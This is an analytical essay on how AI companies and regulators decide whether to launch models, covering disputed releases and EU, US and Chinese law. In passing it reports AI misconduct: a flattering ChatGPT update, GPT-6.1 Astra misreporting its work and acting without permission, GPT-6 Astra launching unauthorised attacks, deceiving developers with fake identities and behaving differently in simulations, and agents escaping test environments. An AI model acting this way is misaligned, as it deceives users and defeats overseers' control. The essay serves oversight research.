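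Both witnesses also had reasons to see Altman unfavourably. Toner had voted to dismiss him, and Murati now runs a competing AI company. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's company xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. These possible motives are a good reason to be careful with testimony that Musk's lawyers selected, but they do not explain why Altman thought GPT-4 Turbo could skip the review.

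Altman could have been right that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a new review. Microsoft's paper described a review that began when a model crossed a capability threshold, and GPT-4 Turbo was a revision of a model that had already been reviewed. Suppose a model needed a new review only if it scored at least ten points higher than its predecessor on a set of dangerous tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo scored four points higher. Altman would then have been right, but not if every newly trained model needed a review. Outsiders cannot tell which rule applied without knowing the thresholds, and OpenAI's senior staff apparently could not agree either.

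The appeal to the legal department is odd in any case. A lawyer can say whether OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft required a review, but the DSB's reviewers were best placed to judge the technical question of whether GPT-4 Turbo was different enough from GPT-4 to pose new risks. A chief executive who can decide that a model falls outside a board's remit can bypass the board without overruling it. OpenAI's 2025 framework handles this better, at least on paper, because the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers an unclear case.

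Murati complained more broadly that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. If she was right, a written ruling on GPT-4 Turbo would have been especially useful. If the DSB had sent Murati, Kwon and the directors a paragraph explaining why the model did or did not need a review, they would all have had the same answer, and Murati would not have had to compare one colleague's recollection with another's.

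### What the trial settled

Musk's lawyers also asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they had hired as an expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. He was not testifying that this had happened, but if it did, his point is sound, because a chief executive who skips a review and gets a harmless model has been lucky and might do the same with a more dangerous one.

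In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit structure, so we can learn little from the verdict about whether GPT-4 Turbo should have gone before the DSB.

Natasha McCauley, who served on OpenAI's board with Toner, testified that they had "real doubts" about trusting what Altman, the chief executive, told them. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, the same month that GPT-4 Turbo came out. The reasons Toner gave included a lack of candour and resistance to oversight. Employees threatened to resign, Altman was back within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. The directors could remove the chief executive but apparently had no routine way to check whether a safety review had taken place, although such a check would have been a far easier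 power to use.

### Whether the board still exists

Toner thought the DSB's procedures had become "less slapdash" during her two years as a director, but she still worried about its "fragility" when she gave her deposition. Her worry was reasonable, because two companies that create a board by agreement can dissolve it when they renegotiate.

Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their partnership in 2025. In September they announced a non-binding memorandum on its next phase in a joint statement (Microsoft, 2025), which mentions a "shared commitment to safety" but not the Deployment Safety Board. A definitive agreement followed in October, and it is unclear whether the board continued under it.

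Some signs suggest that OpenAI had already come to rely on its own bodies. Before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported on its voluntary commitments and said that its Safety Advisory Group assessed risk and its Safety and Security Committee oversaw major releases. Two months later, it gave the DSB no role in the launch rules of its new framework. This is only weak evidence that the board no longer exists, because OpenAI could leave a joint body out of its internal rules and still be bound by contract to consult it.

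If the DSB still had to approve OpenAI's most capable models in September 2026, Microsoft's members may have been able to block the launch of GPT-6 Astra, and Microsoft shares responsibility for letting it go ahead. If the board had lapsed, Microsoft could refuse to put Astra in its own products but could not use the DSB to stop OpenAI from releasing it to everyone else.

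## Disputed launches and who settled them

Most of what outsiders know about disputes over the Deployment Safety Board came from a former employee, a journalist and a lawsuit. Other disputes about AI launches have become public in similar ways. These disputes help us check the published frameworks, because we can sometimes trace an objection from the person who raised it to the person who accepted or rejected it.

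### Bard and the edited risk assessment

Shortly before Google opened Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, to the public in March 2023, it asked employees to try the chatbot. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and a third said its scuba diving tips would probably cause serious injury or death. These comments appear in Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg report that drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers.

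In February an employee had written in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the post, and many agreed that Bard made serious mistakes, but a post there could not block a launch. The formal objection came from Google's responsible innovation team, which was in charge of upholding the company's AI principles. Members of the team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard might do harm and should not launch yet. Their manager, Jen Gennai, overruled them, according to unnamed sources in the Insurance Journal reprint. The New York Times reported that she had edited the reviewers' report and that their recommendation to wait had been lost.

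Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had "added to the list of potential risks from the reviewers" and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. Those leaders then approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose the reviewers listed six risks and concluded that Google should wait. If a manager added two more risks and deleted the conclusion, the senior leaders would see a longer list of risks than the reviewers had written, but might not know that the reviewers opposed launching Bard. Someone may have told the leaders about the objection in person. Google could have removed the doubt with a rule that managers may add comments to a risk evaluation but must pass on the original unchanged.

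The reviewers also knew the company was in a hurry. In December 2022 Google's leaders had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and Gennai had told the team that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored its products on several kinds of readiness. Child safety still required 100%, but Gennai suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Two employees said that ethics reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary.

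Others at Google believed that the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Google called Bard an experiment and added disclaimers, which was a reasonable response to ordinary factual errors but a weaker one to diving advice that could kill someone.

### One week to test GPT-4o

The dispute over GPT-4o in May 2024 was about the time allowed for safety testing. Some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressure to rush a new set of tests to meet the launch date its leaders had set, three people told the Washington Post in a story that the Sun Journal reprinted. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. Testers then compressed the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from staff. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

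A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners and said it had held back some of the model's multimedia features for more safety work.

The two sides largely agree about what happened but disagree about whether completing the tests was enough. The Safety Advisory Group also had to interpret the results, and the preparedness team had warned the group that it would have limited time to do so.

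In April, OpenAI's preparedness team and company leaders, including Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A tester who found a problem would not have to ask the company to cancel a public event, which would make it easier for the tester to speak up and for the leaders to agree. The team also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the fallback plan could help only if the testers found the problem within the week.

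Some OpenAI employees complained that the company had treated its new safety process as an afterthought when it launched GPT-4o, the first big occasion to use it. They expected the model to pass, and nobody is known to have judged it unsafe, so the launch was not an override. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

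OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o could easily lead a reader to assume that whoever approved the May release had months of test results to consider. It describes tests by more than 100 outsiders, who had access to versions of the model from early March to late June. Some of that testing took place after the launch, and may have concerned features that OpenAI was still holding back. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

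### The update that felt slightly off

A year later, OpenAI's testers had enough time to notice a problem but no measurement to prove it. To choose an update to GPT-4o, by then the default model in ChatGPT, the company tried several candidates in A/B tests, which give a new version to some users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it each day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

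OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tested HH by talking to it, which the company calls a "vibe check". The team thought HH seemed off because its replies pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained of absurd flattery, and ChatGPT told one user that their idea of opening a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

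OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank for a company's account of its own launch. OpenAI's launch reviews had no test for sycophancy, which here means telling users what they want to hear. The company wrote that it went with good test results over "the subjective flags of the expert testers" and that "this was the wrong call".

It is less clear how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Perhaps the testers used the word among themselves and gave vaguer formal feedback. If so, a form asking each tester "Would you release this, and if not, why?" would have conveyed the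 objection to whoever made the decision. Neither account identifies that person, although Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the vibe check. The right choice at the time depended partly on the testers' track record, though it is easy to agree with Willison now. Their unease about HH was weak evidence if they had been uneasy about every earlier update and those had gone well, but OpenAI had a much better reason to wait if HH was the first update to bother them. Keeping a record of such hunches, including the wrong ones, would help.

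OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and invented facts, as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It had previously used its tests for deception and invented facts mostly to track progress. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. This is an improvement for objectors, who no longer need a score to support their case. But OpenAI did not give the testers, or anyone else in particular, the power to block a launch.

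The company quickly reversed its decision, but this only partly solved the problem. By Altman's own account, the late-March version it restored had also been too flattering. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. A company can completely undo a bad launch only if it still has a good earlier version and is willing to return to it.

### The open-weight delay

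In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model for the second time in four weeks to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so OpenAI could not undo the release. It makes sense to demand stronger evidence of safety before such a release than before a chatbot update, which the company can roll back.

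Aidan Clark, the research vice-president leading the project, called the model's abilities "phenomenal" but said "our bar for an open source model is high", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Clark also wanted a model the company could be proud of "along every axis", which could include more than safety. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had introduced a competing model, Kimi K2, that week, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to keep improving its own.

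The delay is a good example of caution, but we don't know whether anyone senior wanted to launch sooner. We don't know this about OpenAI's delays in 2026 either.

### Adult mode and the well-being council

In October 2025 Altman announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The same month, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced eight outside experts and described their role as advising the company and asking questions. OpenAI said it would ask the council how erotica might affect users' well-being, but it had already announced the feature, so a negative answer would require the company to back down in public.

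When OpenAI briefed its council of wellbeing advisors on the planned erotic mode in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access them. One member warned against creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot.

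The error rate of OpenAI's age checks also supported the objections to adult mode. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that the checks at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults, an error that would let those minors use the feature. OpenAI nevertheless continued to work on it.

In March OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributed the decision to all three groups in its title, while Android Authority mentioned only staff and investors. The difference matters for judging how much power advisory bodies have. The council's eight members, who had no vote, may have stopped a product that the chief executive had publicly promised, or their advice may have had little effect until investors agreed with it. OpenAI said it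 wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September, the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

OpenAI's staff had argued over a similar issue in 2020, when Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, used the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues shared her worry, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and that in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. The objectors got much of what they wanted that time, though they had no formal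 power to block the product.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the promise about deception

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This is the best-known case of its researchers' concerns stopping the release of a finished model. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report (Zeff, 2026), described two ways the model was worse than its predecessor. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

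In *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, Pearl (2026) thought this sounded more like a model that had botched its work than one that had "gone rogue". But botched work is worse when the model also misreports it. For example, if an agent asked to tidy a folder deletes half the files and reports that it only moved them, the user won't know to restore them from a backup.

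In 2025, OpenAI promised to treat deception, among other problems, as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It seems to have kept that promise with Astra 6.1, a model that was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks unaided. This is stronger evidence than a delay to a mediocre model would be, since OpenAI had more to lose. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that some users promised to switch to Anthropic and that the news came just before OpenAI's developer conference. He credited the company for the decision but worried that a private company was making it at all, because outsiders must trust its account of the tests and of what it does next.

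The standard for stopping a launch is also hard to identify. Jackson pointed to a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, that model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than previous OpenAI models, and it created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to realise that it was in a simulation, although it also attacked targets it had described as real. If doing worse than its predecessor was enough to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, it is unclear why GPT-6 Astra was released. OpenAI may not have had the institute's results when it launched the model, or its own tests may have shown otherwise. A published standard for deception and unauthorised action would let outsiders see why the two decisions differed.

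*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Journal's story appeared. However, the company evidently cooperated with the Journal, since its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, had given the paper an interview. She explained the reasons for the decision but did not say who made the final call or whether anyone had argued for launching.

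### Why leaked cases are a poor guide

| Launch | Who objected | Who decided | Outcome | How the public learned of the dispute or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, March 2023 | Google's risk reviewers | Senior leaders in product, research and business | Launched | Leaks the following month |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Safety staff, about the time for testing | OpenAI's leaders | Launched | Leaks two months later |
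| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers | Someone at OpenAI, not named | Launched, then withdrawn | OpenAI's own account, then interviews with staff |
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | Nobody known | OpenAI; Altman announced it | Delayed | OpenAI's announcement |
| Adult mode, 2026 | The well-being council, staff and investors | Someone at OpenAI, not named | Shelved | Press reports, then OpenAI's confirmation |
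| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | Someone at OpenAI, not named | Cancelled | A press report with an OpenAI interview |

Safety staff won about half the disputes in this table, but that doesn't show how often they win overall, because the disputes they lose are more likely to become public. An employee who objected and lost has a reason to call a journalist, while one who won usually has no story to tell, especially if the company had not yet announced a date and nobody outside noticed the delay. Lawsuits add to the imbalance because lawyers look for decisions that went wrong, as Musk's did with GPT-4 Turbo.

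Public reports can greatly overstate how often objectors lose. Suppose objectors win 80 of 100 launch disputes across the industry and lose 20. If half of the defeats leak but only one in twenty of the victories becomes known, the public hears of ten defeats and four victories. Objectors would seem to lose 71% of the time when they actually lose 20%.

Companies can bias the record the other way by announcing their cautious decisions and keeping quiet about the rest. After its model broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs until late August. Amodei himself revealed that Anthropic had delayed Mythos. These disclosures are welcome, but a company that publicised every delay and concealed every override would look more careful than it was. Fear of dismissal would also stop some employees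 from leaking overrides. We therefore can't correct the record just by assuming that caution won many more disputes than we hear about.

The known cases probably also make objectors seem right more often than they are. We know about the testers' doubts over HH because users hated it. If users had been happy, OpenAI would have had little reason to publish an essay about those doubts. Many warnings may have preceded launches that turned out fine, but hardly anyone reports on those.

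All this makes it hard to judge from leaks whether safety staff should have a veto. No safety reviewer in the table is known to have held one, so we can't compare these launches with similar ones that a reviewer could have refused. A veto can also work without anyone using it. If a team at Google knew that a reviewer could stop Bard, it might fix the diving advice before asking for approval, and leaks would then show no refusal. But a veto might have delayed GPT-4o for weeks over a process complaint, even though the staff who complained expected the model to pass.

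Leaks are also an unreliable basis for ranking companies. Five of the six cases come from OpenAI, but OpenAI also gets a lot of press attention, has many former employees who speak openly, and has published more about some of its mistakes than its competitors have about theirs. A company with no known disputes may listen to its safety staff, or its staff may be afraid to object.

The Bard dispute alone shows that a manager who can edit a risk assessment may remove an objection before it reaches the people deciding, even if this happens rarely. To learn how often it happens, outsiders would need the total number of objections as well as the number of overrides. Five overrides out of six objections would be far more alarming than five out of two hundred.

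## What the law makes developers record, and when a government can block a launch

Outsiders would depend less on leaks if the law made companies report their disputes. A law can make a developer describe who decides on launches, make it record why it released a particular model, or let a government stop the release. If Heron's developer only had to describe who decides, it could comply just by naming its chief executive. A duty to record the decision would also make it write down why it thought Heron was safe enough. In either case, it could still launch Heron on Friday unless a government had the power to stop it.

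The European Union has all three kinds of rule. California, New York and Illinois mostly use the kinds that require description and recording. China requires companies to file many AI services with a regulator before the public can use them.

### What Europe's code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Most of these developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that gives them one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that bears on launches. Its Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for risk into four jobs and describes an arrangement that the Commission will presume to be adequate.

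| Responsibility | The job | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Supporting and checking that work, including by assessing risks | An executive who does not run research or products |
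| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole system is adequate | A head of internal audit, for example |

The separate monitoring executive is the most useful part of this arrangement because, unlike Cohere's chief scientist, this person would not be judging their own project. But the measure doesn't give the monitor a veto, and it has no rule for settling disputes between the monitor and the executives who run research or products. A company could adopt the whole arrangement and still let its chief executive overrule the monitor every time.

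Two other measures address the gap between formal and actual authority. Under Measure 8.2, management must ensure that the people with these jobs have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture". It lists letting staff challenge decisions and not retaliating against anyone who reports a risk to the authorities only as examples.

The code also allows signatories to launch a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. They must generally define measurable levels of risk and leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that miss some of what a model can do. Heron's score of 68, just below the warning score of 70, would be harder to accept under this rule. However, the company itself sets the levels and the margin, and decides whether the risks are acceptable.

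The company must then defend that determination in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Under Measure 7.2, the company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it made its decision. OpenAI's practice of recording when its reasoning might stop holding, described earlier, closely follows the wording of the second requirement.

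The AI Office gets the report without redactions, apart from any that national security laws require. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 working days later, provided it sends an interim version with the justification without delay. An official who reads the report on Heron on launch day could therefore find a serious flaw when people are already using the model.

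### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act allows a fine for ignoring such a request, generally up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual sales. For a company with sales of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million.

The Commission would normally take other steps first, such as asking for documents, demanding access to the model and testing it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls withdrawal and recall the most extreme measures available. Before requesting any of these measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The European Commission's *Evaluations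 and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, covers how developers must provide access and how they can answer preliminary findings.

These steps protect developers from hasty decisions, but they take time, so the Commission's power is closer to reversing a launch than vetoing one. It might be able to restrict a model before launch if it already knew of a danger, perhaps from an earlier version. But developers don't need its approval to launch, and the Model Report arrives too late to give much warning.

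The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves took effect. The Commission called technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and said it would use the new powers only when these were not enough (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies received them.

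On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded developers that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall their models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously publicly linked a possible recall to particular incidents, in this case those in which AI agents had broken out of test environments, including the attack on Hugging Face.

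By 6 December the Commission had not publicly used the power. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

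Those investigations may test how far the Act reaches, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped and did damage during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think the exemption puts such testing outside the AI Office's authority. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can have a model withdrawn from sale but can do little about it while its developer is testing it.

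The AI Office also needs people who can tell a good safety argument from a bad one. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit and for much better pay. Thirty-six skilled people could examine one or two suspect models closely, but they would struggle to do so for every major launch, particularly if several companies released models in the same month.

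### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and model reports, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The bill defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power.

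The framework must cover internal governance, including how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The Act doesn't prescribe who makes that decision, so a company can give it to a board, a committee or one executive, with or without a veto for its safety staff.

For each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law firm ZwillGen points out that a system card can serve as this report. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details. Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of the risk from internal use.

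SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, which gives the law more force than the disclosure duties alone would. If Anthropic's framework under SB 53 required the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval for a launch, and Anthropic released Heron without it, the company would be breaking the law, and the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. OpenAI's chief executive could reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice without breaking this rule, because OpenAI's framework allows it. A company therefore takes on more legal risk when it promises its safety staff more power, which gives companies an unfortunate incentive to promise less.

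A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. A $1 million fine is unlikely to deter a company from launching a product worth billions, although a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might.

The Act's whistleblower rules do more for an objector. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. They are protected even if nobody has broken a rule. This helps the biologist who thinks the tests on Heron missed a route to a weapon, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's own complaint procedures are poorly suited to that objection.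 An engineer from the sales team who spotted the same problem might not be covered, though California's general law protects workers who report a suspected breach of the law.

Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and tell officers and directors about the reports at least quarterly. None of these procedures puts a launch on hold. If a complaint accuses an officer of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that officer. Meta's plan to send every report to its Chief AI Officer could undermine the purpose of this exception if a report accused that officer.

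Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the Act with ten governance principles and found that it matched them only partially or vaguely. It questioned whether a law centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk. That criticism is fair if the aim is to stop a dangerous release, but disclosure can still make companies more careful, and it gives other people something to check.

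Governor Gavin Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It has strongly influenced New York's RAISE Act. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law much closer to California's. When the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

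The ban would have given objectors a legal standard that a company couldn't change. A member of OpenAI's SAG could have told the chief executive that releasing Heron was illegal, not just unwise. But "unreasonable" is vague, and a court might not have ruled until long after the launch.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Audits could reveal that a safety review never took place, the kind of failure that went unnoticed at the Deployment Safety Board, but an annual audit may come many months after the launch.

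### Would anyone learn of a rejected recommendation?

Suppose OpenAI's SAG finds Heron's safeguards too weak and the chief executive releases Heron anyway. Neither these laws nor the European code expressly requires OpenAI to disclose that it rejected the SAG's recommendation.

| Rule | Describe who decides | Record the launch decision | Power to stop a release | Disclose a rejected recommendation |
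|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, in the framework | Yes, in a Model Report to the AI Office | The Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall | Not expressly |
| California SB 53 | Yes, as part of internal governance | Public summary of risk assessments and results | None | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, through the framework | Similar to California | None | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, through the framework | Annual audits from 2028 | None | No |

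The European code comes closest. A description of how OpenAI decided to release Heron would be badly incomplete without the SAG's objection, and an AI Office official could reasonably complain. But Measure 7.2 specifically mentions only advice from outside the company, such as the views of independent evaluators, so a developer could write that its chief executive "considered the advice of internal experts" and argue that this was enough. Signatories must also keep track of "key decisions" in case the AI Office asks for evidence, so an official who suspected an override could request the details.

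The public would probably learn less. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary has to cover the results and safeguards in general terms but need not explain how the company reached its decision.

California bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The attorney general would have a good case if OpenAI announced that its safety advisers had endorsed Heron when they had opposed it, but a much weaker one if OpenAI said nothing about its advisers. The rule could therefore encourage companies to say less about who agreed to a launch.

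An auditor in Illinois might see the SAG's recommendation. But if the auditor only has to check whether the company followed its framework, they could correctly report that it did.

The remaining option is a whistleblower. A SAG member who believes Heron is dangerous can tell California's attorney general about the override, and the AI Office has launched its own whistleblower tool. Both routes require one person to risk a career, and the official who hears the complaint may be unable to publish it. It would be simpler to add a line to Measure 7.2 requiring developers to report any internal safety recommendation they rejected, and why. That would help the AI Office's small staff decide which launches to examine first.

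### Federal bills and OpenAI's shared limits

Federal testing of frontier models in the United States began as a voluntary arrangement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test major new models before and after release. The agreements gave the institute no power to block a launch. Still, government testers can find dangers that a company missed, and the company would find it hard to ignore them.

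In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Developers would not have to pass the tests, but the department would see the model before the public did.

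On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten by the company.

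The word "imminent" could exclude many of the cases that worry people most. If government scientists showed that Heron would help a novice make a biological weapon, but that the work would take a year, a judge might not call the danger imminent, even though the risk is catastrophic and the release can't be undone if the weights are public. The government would also have to gather its evidence before the launch, while the developer held most of it. But a judge has no stake in Heron's sales and no reason to please the president. Requiring a court order protects well against officials who want to block a model for political reasons, and a lower standard, such as "serious and substantiated" risk, would keep that protection.

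On 30 November, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed instead that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and that a company wanting to pass a limit first show that it has adequate safeguards. The limits would change over time. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is about the same as in a choice between eight equally likely options, so a lower figure means better prediction.

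Somebody would have to judge whether a company had complied. Perplexity could help establish that Heron had reached a limit, but it can't show whether Heron's safeguards are adequate, which is mostly what people argued about in the disputed launches. If each company judged its own safeguards, the limits would add little to the existing frameworks. If the companies judged one another, rivals would have a commercial reason to refuse approval, or might approve each other's models expecting the same in return. Microsoft and OpenAI had trouble making a joint board work even though they were partners and its only two members. A government or an independent body would be a better judge, but it would need access to the models and some way to punish a company that launched anyway.

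The measure is also disputed. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that the measure would push companies towards reinforcement learning. A company could stay under the limit by training Heron to do tasks better without improving its text prediction. The judge would then need the power to consider more than the perplexity figure.

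### China's filing requirement

China already requires something close to permission to launch. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, a company offering the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. This category is broad enough to include a general-purpose chatbot. The rule is formally about filing, but a company can't properly launch unless the Cyberspace Administration of China accepts its filing, so in practice the regulator can block a launch.

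If Heron were a Chinese chatbot, its developer would have to test it and submit the results before the launch. A 2024 technical standard called for at least 2,000 test questions and for the model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Someone inside the company who objected to the launch could point to these figures, whereas OpenAI's framework has no such definite standard.

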